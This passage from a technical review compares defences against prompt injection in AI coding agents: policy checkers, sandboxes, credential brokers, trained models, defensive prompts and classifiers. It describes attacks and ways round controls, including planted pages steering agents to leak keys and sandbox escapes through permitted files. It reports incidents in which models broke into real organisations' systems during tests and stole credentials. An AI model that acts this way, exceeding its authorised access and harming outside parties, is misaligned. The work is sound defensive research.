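The policy allows some harmful actions. In the running example, the planted page could give the version number of a corrupted package, and the assistant would install that version as planned. A policy could reject every version number from the web, but then the assistant couldn't make the repair. The problem is worst when the user tells the assistant to follow outside text, as in "do everything on this to-do list". With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 5 of 24 adaptive attacks on tasks of this kind got past Progent.

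An attack can put false text in an assistant's answer without causing a forbidden tool call. For example, the planted page could lead the assistant to tell the developer that the deployment key has expired and that they should enter a new one on a certain website. Neither design checks whether such a report is true. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output.

Finally, some actions may bypass the checker. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but the proxy doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also assumes tools have clear meanings. A policy for "publish release" is easy to write, but one for mouse clicks or open-ended shell commands is not. CaMeL's interpreter may also be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing its Python-based language with a simpler one, because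 features such as reflection, which lets a program inspect and alter itself, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

### When an attack success rate of zero means little

If a trained model resists every attack in a test, the result is evidence about the model, because nothing in its design made a successful attack impossible. For CaMeL, an ASR of zero may follow from the design. If every attacker goal in a benchmark needs a tool call that the plan lacks or the policy denies, no attack can succeed, however it is worded. Running the benchmark then mainly checks the code for bugs, and 10,000 more attacks of the same kind would add very little evidence. CaMeL's ASR of zero on AgentDyn is even weaker evidence, because an agent that can't complete any task may also be unable to complete the attacker's.

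Suppose a checker makes 95% of attackers' goals impossible, but the other 5% can be achieved through permitted calls or a route it doesn't cover. The ASR would be 0% on a benchmark that included only blocked goals, but an attacker who knew the policy could choose a goal from the remaining 5%.

The more useful measurements are therefore how often the policy is wrong, what share of the agent's possible actions the checker covers, and how much utility is lost. To find policy errors, testers can replace the model with one that always obeys the attacker, as Aljumaily and colleagues did, so that only the checker can block the attack. False alarms, such as CaMeL's 26 in 97 harmless tasks, show where the policy is too strict. The share of actions covered is harder to measure because testers must first list every way the agent can affect the outside world.

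### A check that relies on the model

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also checks each tool call before it takes effect, but without a fixed policy. When the agent proposes a call, the harness weakens anything in the outside text that could act as an instruction, then runs the agent's model again with the same history. If no similar call appears in the second run, the harness treats the original as the result of an injection.

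In the running example, the weakened page still contains the package version, so the assistant still proposes to edit the configuration. The page no longer includes the instruction to send the deployment key, so the assistant doesn't propose that call in this run, and the harness blocks it in the original run. The comparison allows for small differences between runs but is meant to catch a changed argument, such as a new recipient.

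Across four models and two benchmarks, fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against AttriGuard. AttriGuard lowered utility by about 3% and roughly doubled the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL also had a 0% attack success rate, but it lowered utility by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

The two 0% results are different kinds of evidence. AttriGuard sits outside the agent, but it is a model-level protection because it works only if the weakening removes the attacker's influence and the model then behaves differently. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence raised the attack success rate against AttriGuard to 6.6% with Gemini 2.5. Under adaptive attack, the rates for the other defences that had done well against fixed attacks rose to between 29.5% and 82.0%. He and colleagues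 acknowledge that AttriGuard is "not provably robust", and they exclude cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action.

### Should permission depend on the model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026, argues that an agent's permission to act should never depend on how its model behaves. A user, administrator or developer should set the policy, and nothing the agent reads should be able to loosen it. A monitor would then apply the same check to a forbidden action whether it resulted from a prompt injection, a mistake or the model's own goals.

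The researchers accept that robust models and model-based defences can prevent many attacks, but argue that these are not enough, because a model has to interpret ambiguous language to decide what the user has authorised, and its behaviour can change between runs or when an attacker alters the input. Adding a second model as a guard may help less than expected, because attackers can optimise against each model separately and combine the results.

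SecPO's resistance to adaptive attacks shows that a model can be much less fragile than this suggests. The point about ambiguity is harder to answer, but it applies to policies too, since someone has to turn the user's request into exact rules. Progent uses a language model for this, and the researchers regard checking such rules against what the user meant as an unsolved problem. Their argument is therefore stronger for rules that stay the same for every task, such as one that lets the deployment key go only to the company's own publishing service, than for rules that a model has to work out from each request.

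Another objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will break through any external control, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face's systems. The researchers reply that the controls in that case were incomplete, because the shared package service could still make outside requests for the agents and carry messages between their sandboxes.

This explains the failure but is hard to refute, because after any breach a defender of outside controls can say that some route was left uncovered. Herley criticised similar unfalsifiable claims. To make the claim testable, developers would have to list in advance the routes a control covers and let attackers look for others. Explicit rules make this easier, because people can inspect them, and tightening a rule never permits something that was previously forbidden, whereas retraining a model might.

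## How much do sandboxes and isolated credentials reduce harm?

Policy checks work best when it is clear what each tool does, but a shell can run almost any command. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so nobody has to work out in advance what the command will do. In a 2026 experiment with 88 harmful commands, 45 ran only after the experimenter removed the sandbox. That sandbox had been on and working as intended, but several incidents the same year began with test environments that were connected to the internet by mistake.

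### What the two controls enforce

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits. When a program inside the sandbox tries to open a file or a network connection, the system checks the request against fixed rules and blocks it if they don't allow it. Rewording a command shouldn't help an attacker, because the system checks the file or server that the program ultimately tries to access.

A credential broker is a program that holds an agent's keys and uses them on its behalf, like the proxy in Anthropic's deployment guide. A broker can also issue a temporary token, such as one that works on a single project for a few minutes. An attacker who takes over the agent could then steal the token but not the key.

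A tester can measure the share of harmful actions that a sandbox blocks and the share of legitimate work it denies. For a credential, the main quantity is its reach, the damage a thief could do with it before it stops working. Both controls also have a rate of wrong configuration, the share of the time that they are not in force because of a mistake. If a wrongly configured sandbox blocks nothing, then

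share of harm removed = b × (1 − m)

where b is the share of harm that the sandbox blocks when it is set up correctly, and m is the rate of wrong configuration.

### The same commands with and without a sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system in which fixed rules check each command an agent proposes and a sandbox limits what the command can do. Jing assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. Jing then gave the agent the same harmful commands, disguised to get past the rules, with the sandbox on and with it off.

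Of the 88 commands that allowed a valid comparison, 45 were refused with the sandbox on and ran with it off. None did the reverse. If the sandbox had made no difference, this result would be as unlikely as 45 coin tosses all landing the same way. The size of the effect, 51% of commands, is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 61%.

The 51% is not the share of working attacks that the sandbox stopped. Only five of the original 94 commands had an effect with the sandbox on, so many of the other 43 probably failed or did nothing with or without it. If all 45 would have done damage, and those five would also have worked without the sandbox, it stopped 45 of 50 working attacks, or 90%.

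Three of the five commands that had an effect deleted files in the project folder, which the sandbox allows. The fourth result was unclear because the agent had created temporary files of its own. The fifth deleted a file outside the folder without any error or warning, so a test that only looked for error messages would have missed it. Jing found that the sandbox restricted deleting less strictly than writing.

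Removing the sandbox also removed a rule that automatically refused any request for wider access, so the experiment measured their combined effect. The rule accounted for only four refusals in the full set, so most of the effect probably came from the sandbox.

### A prediction that matched by coincidence

Jing also used 117 disguised commands to estimate how much each part of the system contributes. The estimate relied on a simplified software model to predict what the sandbox would do.

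| Controls in place | Disguised commands let through | Legitimate operations denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Basic rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full set of checks and modelled sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

By this estimate, the sandbox stops three-quarters of the commands that get past the other checks. The real sandbox gave a similar overall result. Of the 66 commands that could be used to judge it, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. But the model had predicted that a different five would get through. It was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks a program from writing to a file also blocks it from deleting the file.

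The close match between 7.7% and 7.6% therefore only weakly supports the model. For the same 66 commands, the model predicted 3.0%. The comparison with the sandbox on and off is better evidence because it used the real sandbox.

### Legitimate work that the sandbox denies

According to the last row of the table, the sandbox would deny 6 of 54 legitimate operations (11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 22%). This figure is a corrected prediction, not a count of real denials. The model originally predicted 11 denials, but Jing reviewed them and found that five were read-only operations that the real sandbox permits.

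Jing traces the remaining denials to a mismatch between the two controls. The rules allowed the agent to change files in the project folder and a temporary area, but the sandbox let it write only in the session's working folder. A developer could avoid some of the denials by matching the two boundaries, though a larger writable area also gives an attacker more to damage.

Refusing a random 11% of all operations would have blocked as much legitimate work as the sandbox did but stopped only 11% of attacks, so the sandbox is much better. Denials can add up over a long task, but they would probably cluster on the same few kinds of step, which the developer could fix in advance.

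### Telling the model to ask first

A developer could instead use a defensive prompt that tells the model to get approval before any dangerous action. Jing gave such a prompt to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each model judge 150 commands five times. By majority answer, Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Nearly all of the 30 legitimate commands also went through.

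These results make the prompt look worse than it would be with an attentive user, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming a hijacked agent would approve its own requests. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its answers, and a careful person could have refused the dangerous requests. The models were also inconsistent. Their five answers to the same command agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

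The prompt and the sandbox also faced different samples of commands, so their success rates are only roughly comparable. Jing alone designed both the system and the attacks on it, and used one computer with one version of Windows. Another sandbox might do better or worse, and outside attackers might find methods that Jing did not consider.

The experiment also showed why a sandbox is useful. In a first attempt without one, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and left out six commands that could have reached the live system again, leaving 88 of the original 94.

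### Test environments left open by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, had left it available without either company noticing.

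The six runs affected three organisations, and the models got in using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, while an internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

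Testing a correctly configured sandbox doesn't measure the risk that someone will misconfigure it. A sandbox could block every outgoing connection in the test and still offer no protection in use because someone left it open.

How long a mistake lasts matters as much as how often one happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes one mistake a year that opens its sandbox to the internet, and takes three months to notice it. The sandbox is open 25% of the time, and its 70% reduction in harm falls to 52.5%. If the company instead tests every day whether it can reach the internet from inside the sandbox, it will find the mistake within a day. The sandbox is then open at most 0.3% of the time and removes 69.8% of the harm. Anthropic says that checking all routes to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

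Once the network was open, the outcome depended on the models' own judgement, because Anthropic runs these tests without the classifiers that protect its public products. In one of the company's later simulations of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training could therefore prevent more than half of the harm from an open sandbox, but 30% is far too high for training to be the only defence. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

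Model-level protections outside the agent, such as classifiers, might also have helped. Anthropic checked its classifiers against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the ones for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while the ones in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which the isolation failed. A run appears in the count only if the environment was open and the model then used the opening to do harm:

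share of runs with an incident = share with an open network × chance of harm when it is open

Six incidents could come from six open runs that all ended in harm, or from 6,000 open runs of which only six did. In the second case, the isolation would have failed a thousand times as often. Anthropic would need to count the harmless open runs to know which case is true.

The result also depends heavily on which runs are included. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious. Seven harmful runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although the isolation had not changed.

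The runs were not independent either. Four of the seven attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, and all seven took place in environments from the same partner. One mistake in setting up an exercise can affect every run of it, so the number of separately configured environments matters more than the number of runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 environments is open by mistake, a company would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen ones and find none open.

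The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more useful count from a later incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

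AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the 10 in 122 measures what agents did with an open network, not how often a sandbox fails. The rate depended heavily on the model. All 10 runs came from two models, GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35 runs, or 3%) and Mythos 5 (9 of 43, or 21%). These rates are rough because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The sandbox around AISI's own systems was never breached, and no agent tried to break out of it. It blocked everything AISI meant it to block, but it did not protect the people outside whom the agents targeted. Researchers who measure how much harm a sandbox prevents should therefore state whose losses they count.

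### What a stolen credential can reach

In one of the incidents at Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which held credentials that the model stole and used to get into a company database. If a broker outside the scanner had held those credentials, the attack might have ended at the scanner.

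*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. This suggests that isolating credentials could prevent a good deal of harm, but Martin gives no percentage.

There is little measured evidence on credential isolation. The closest figures in Jing's experiments are for approvals, which work like credentials because each one authorises an action. At first, the system blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. When Jing made each approval valid for a single use, the system blocked all such attempts.

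A second change tied each approval to the exact contents of the file the agent wanted to run. The system then blocked 90.3% of attempts to alter something after approval, up from 61.3%. In a separate test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file before the change, and none of the seven ran after it. These results support narrow, single-use permissions, but they don't show how much a company would save by moving its passwords and keys to a broker.

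A company can estimate part of that reduction in harm without staging attacks, by listing what each credential gives access to and what a thief could do there. If the deployment key can publish all 20 of a company's packages and its replacement can publish only one, the key's reach falls by 95%, provided each package is worth about the same to an attacker. Most of the benefit disappears if the remaining package is the one every customer installs.

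Shortening a credential's life also reduces its reach, but less so against fast attackers. If a token works for L minutes, a thief steals it at a random moment in that time and takes d minutes to use it, the chance that it still works is

1 − d / L

for any d smaller than L. A person who needs half an hour to use a one-hour token has a 50% chance of success. An AI agent that needs one minute has a 98% chance. Limiting what the token opens works equally well against both.

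### Harm that gets out through permitted files

A correctly configured sandbox can still leave a way out. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes seven findings that Pillar Security published in July 2026 about the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Typically, a planted instruction led the agent to write a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file.

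Pillar sorted the findings by cause. Some sandboxes relied on a list of forbidden actions that didn't cover everything the operating system could do. Some treated settings files as harmless data, although other programs handle them as code. Others approved commands by name without properly checking what they would do, or let the agent reach powerful background services. Cursor's developer and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products, while Google judged its two Antigravity findings hard to exploit and left them unpatched.

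*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks. In Pillar's typical case, that boundary was the project folder. The sandbox treated the folder as the agent's own, but the developer's other programs trusted its contents.

A sandbox test that ends when the agent finishes would record no escape, because the harmful file has not run yet. The tester has to open the project afterwards with the programs a developer would normally use and check whether anything outside the sandbox has changed. Jing's experiment measured the immediate effects of single commands, so it would miss this kind of delayed harm.

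Pillar's researchers spent several months looking for weaknesses and reported seven findings in four products. Each of these sandboxes had at least one way out that its developer had missed. The findings don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were deliberately looking for flaws, and a product with no reported flaws may have had less attention.

### Estimates that age

A sandbox can become less protective over the years even if its rules stay the same, because attackers get better at finding flaws in the software that enforces them. Tests on simulated company networks show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended test network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

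AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into this network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs and the median time and cost.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
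| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer. The table measures the effort an attacker needs for a breach, in the terms that Littlewood and colleagues proposed. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network would have looked secure against AI attackers. Half of the break-ins with GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than about $170.

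Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a network, which is a different task from escaping a sandbox. The models also ran with their safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely the coding assistant is to escape. They do show that defences that stop one model every time may fail every time against a later one.

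Results also depend on the choice of test. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently. A company that relied on the September result alone could easily have overestimated its protection.

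AISI has also tried to measure the general trend by estimating how long cybersecurity tasks would take a human expert and finding the longest ones that models complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second, so a safety margin based on the first estimate would have run out much sooner than planned.

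AISI had an incident of its own in July. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access in its tests and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

Developers can restrict access to their strongest models, but this may give defenders only a few extra months. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cybersecurity. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps.

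Credential isolation should stay effective longer than a sandbox, because a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox doesn't expose a key kept outside it. The broker that holds the key may have flaws of its own, so a company should retest it whenever a stronger model becomes available.

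## What happens when both kinds are tested on the same tasks?

Studies that test model-level protection and architectural controls on the same tasks have produced conflicting results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that training against injection cut attack success by more than half, while two architectural controls had no detectable benefit. In tests that counted an attack only if it took effect, similar controls stopped nearly all attacks. The results conflict partly because the tests count an attack as successful at different points.

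### Training and controls in INFUSE

INFUSE, published in October 2026, contains 56 attacks and 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a real shell. The harness, mini-SWE-agent, lets the agent run one shell command per turn. The attacker's instruction is placed in something the agent is likely to read, such as a file or the output of a command. Across 19 models with no added defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6%.

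Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using 20 of the 56 attacks. They tested Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, on 400 combinations of attack and task. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Both reductions are very unlikely to be due to chance.

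They tested the architectural controls on 200 combinations with five other models. One control was adapted from Progent, which allows only tool calls that match a rule. The other used ideas from CaMeL, which restricts actions and data flows according to the user's request.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL-style | ASR, Progent | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL-style | Utility, Progent |
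|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither control produced a statistically detectable reduction, but each figure comes from only 200 runs, so the test could have missed a moderate reduction. For GPT-4o mini, the results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 13 percentage points, but not with one proportionally as large as Meta-SecAlign's. Progent cut utility by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with utility figures.

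The only clear change in ASR was an increase from 6.5% to 27.1% when Sonnet 4.6 ran with Progent. Progent only blocks commands and can't carry out an attack, so either the model's behavior or the scoring must have changed. The 6.5% baseline may also be too low, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute Sonnet 4.6's low ASR on the full benchmark to a spending limit that cut its runs short.

The comparison is limited because no model was used in both tests and the Meta-SecAlign results don't include utility. *DefenseComposer* (2026) shows why utility matters. On a set of AgentDojo tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an ASR of 0% both with and without Meta-SecAlign, but each version completed only 2 of 40 legitimate tasks. In one failed run, the undefended model wrote a plan in prose instead of calling a tool. The same Llama model completed 45% of INFUSE's tasks when there was no attack,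 so it could at least act on those tasks.

### Defensive prompts and guard classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tested five more defences on the same 20 attacks, but on up to ten tasks that they chose because agents had been especially vulnerable on them. The average attack success rate with no defence was 58.2% on these tasks, so the results for these five defences should be compared with that figure.

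| Defence | Average ASR | Reduction from 58.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to follow only the user's request | 14.3% | 75% |
| Markers around outside text | 25.7% | 56% |
| Rewriting outside text to remove instructions | 41.9% | 28% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% | 24% |

The most effective prompt put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and added a reminder after every command's output. Its effect on utility ranged from a gain of 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to a loss of 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. The two guards are classifiers for unsafe chat messages, so their weak results may not apply to classifiers trained to detect injections. The averages also cover slightly different sets of runs, because four of the five models were tested with the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks.

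INFUSE used only attacks fixed in advance, which favours defensive prompts and training. Adaptive attackers have beaten Meta-SecAlign and several defensive prompts in at least 95% of scenarios on other benchmarks.

A prompt's wording can greatly change how often attacks succeed, even when the attacker doesn't adapt. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a service that another developer's coding agent has to test, and who plants instructions in the service's error messages. In the main test, attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini. A general warning about unsafe instructions lowered these rates to 94.7% and 66.0%, and a detailed list of forbidden actions lowered them to 6.0% and 11.3%. But with that list in place, the agents carried out only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar, legitimate requests.

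### Why the controls may have shown no effect

The controls in INFUSE were partial versions of the originals. Progent was designed for separate tools with defined arguments, such as one that sends an email to a named recipient. INFUSE's agents have only a shell, so the adapted version splits each command into parts and checks them against a list. The original CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. The adapted version still uses a fixed policy based on the user's request, but the agent reads the planted text before deciding what to do. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to these adaptations.

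The developers' own code does much better on AgentDojo, where each tool has a defined purpose. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that 24 of 629 attacks (3.8%) succeeded against Progent and none against CaMeL. Agents completed 59 of 97 legitimate tasks with Progent and 29 with CaMeL.

The choice of attacks also put the controls at a disadvantage. INFUSE has 11 attacks that steal data, but none of them was among the 20 in this comparison. Limits on data flows should be most reliable against attacks of this kind, such as stealing the coding assistant's deployment key.

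Nguyen and colleagues describe 12 of the 20 attacks individually. Eleven edit a file, for instance to lower a package's version number or give an account more privileges, and the twelfth loosens file permissions. A coding agent has to edit files to do its job, so a rule that allows edits may allow these attacks too. Jing's sandbox had the same weakness, since it let harmful commands delete files in the project folder.

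The scoring may have hidden some of the controls' effect by counting blocked attacks as successful. It used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's reasoning or actions. The prompt included an instruction to count even partial compliance, and the matching guidelines for human annotators included unsuccessful attempts. When a control blocked a command, the harness ran a harmless placeholder instead, but the agent's reasoning could still show an intention to comply.

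The results with GPT-4o mini as the agent fit this explanation. Progent cut the agent's task completion rate from 54% to 17%, so it must have blocked many commands, yet the ASR hardly changed. Either most of the attacks used commands that Progent allowed, or the judge counted blocked attempts as successes.

Random errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151. At these error rates, a control that cut the true ASR from 40% to zero would still lower the measured ASR from about 29% to 9%. However, consistently counting blocked attempts as successes could hide the effect completely.

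### Where to score success

A test can count an attack as successful when the model decides to follow planted text, when it calls the tool, or when the harm occurs. Training that makes the model ignore planted text prevents all three, but a sandbox prevents only the harm, so its benefit appears only in a test that measures whether the harm occurs.

Aljumaily and colleagues scored the same runs in two ways, by whether the model proposed the attacker's call and by whether the attacker's goal was carried out. These are their results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

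| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call | Attacker's goal carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% |
| Defensive prompt | 55% | 55% |
| Defensive prompt and marked outside text | 42% | 40% |
| List of allowed tools | 88% | 67% |
| Hardened checks on each call's arguments | 81% | 22% |
| Monitor that allows only what the task requires | 84% | 8% |

The monitor let through about a seventh as many attacks as the defensive prompt did. Judged only by proposals, though, the prompt looks far better than the monitor, which seems to do almost nothing. If Aljumaily and colleagues had recorded only proposals, they would have found, as Nguyen and colleagues did, that architectural controls made no detectable difference.

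Scoring proposals also requires deciding what counts as a proposal. When two of the researchers labelled 200 runs by hand, they disagreed on eight, mostly over whether to count malformed or reworded versions of the attacker's call.

INFUSE also scores runs with automatic checks for evidence of the attack, such as a changed file or a stolen credential. Nguyen and colleagues don't give this score for Meta-SecAlign or the two controls, but they compare it with the judge's across all the runs. The checks confirmed 5,206 (61%) of the 8,573 runs that the judge had flagged, and flagged another 1,022 that it had not. The researchers examined 50 disagreements. When only the judge had flagged a run, the agent had usually begun to comply without producing the result the attacker wanted. Runs flagged only by the checks were usually ones where the agent's ordinary work happened to resemble the attack.

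The choice of score also changes the ranking of models. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of the 19 models when scored by the judge (3.2%), but only the seventh lowest when scored by the checks (11.4%).

The final state is the best thing to score when estimating losses, because a blocked attempt to steal a key does the company little harm. But checks of the final state can miss harm that appears later, such as when another program runs a planted file the next day. They also can't distinguish a blocked attack from one the model never attempted, so testers should record both the attempt and the outcome.

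### Other studies that test both kinds

Li and colleagues count an attack on AgentDyn as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. All the results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Defence | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (defensive prompt) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
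| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training) | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT (plan, rules and model checks) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent (rules) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan and rules) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Here the architectural controls had a lower ASR than Meta-SecAlign, the opposite of the result in INFUSE, but they reduced utility far more. DRIFT makes a plan and a set of rules from the user's request, then uses a model to judge whether to allow departures from them. It kept more than half of GPT-4o's utility and stopped nearly all the attacks.

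Li and colleagues consider Meta-SecAlign the most practical of these defences. However, the Llama model it is based on had an ASR of 11.9% without the training, so the training reduced attack success by only about 25%, compared with 74% in INFUSE. The untrained model completed 10% of AgentDyn's legitimate tasks, and it may have failed at many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. Li and colleagues also used a single fixed style of attack, which they describe as relatively weak against the latest models.

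*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used stronger attacks, in which a language model rewrote each injection for up to 12 rounds. It usually counted an attack as successful if the agent requested the malicious tool call, even if the call never ran. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps, agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had an ASR of 50.0% and a utility of 82.5% with no defence. With DRIFT, ASR was 22.9% and utility was 70.5%. With CaMeL, ASR was 0% and utility was 33.7%.

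CaMeL's planning model never reads the planted text, so it has no reason to request the attacker's call. DRIFT can block a call after the agent requests it, but the test may still count that as a successful attack. This scoring could help explain why DRIFT did so much worse here than on AgentDyn, although the stronger attacks probably contributed. CaMeL's 0% may be too favourable, because an attack counted as a failure if the planted text never reached the agent.

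Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 2.1% and a utility of 22.9% on AppWorld, but Wang and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the other defences because it runs on a different model. They also tested CaMeL on Terminal-Bench, a set of shell tasks, and it completed none of them. INFUSE's agents work in a shell too, so the full version of CaMeL might have stopped every attack in INFUSE only because it couldn't do the tasks.

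Two other 2026 studies clearly favour enforcement by ordinary software. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* describes Argus, which enforces a policy in the operating system. Argus defended successfully more than 15 times as often as either of two defensive prompts, at similar utility. Both prompts provided almost no protection, whereas the best prompt in INFUSE cut attack success by 75%. One possible reason is that INFUSE's judge could detect any change a prompt made to the model's decisions, but INFUSE and the Argus study also used different prompts and attacks.

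*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for filtering known secrets out of text, but much weaker evidence about agents, which can do harm through tools without revealing a secret in an answer.

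Architectural controls and model training are hard to compare fairly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) leaves out controls such as CaMeL, on the grounds that a reliable comparison needs tasks in which both security and utility depend on outside text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that CaMeL replaces the agent's normal loop, so testers have to run it live and can't apply it to recordings of another agent. Progent needed new rules for each benchmark in that study, and a control can easily look ineffective if testers adapt it poorly.

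### Moving the same attacks to another harness

Nguyen and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in mini-SWE-agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex's command-line version, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. The share ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

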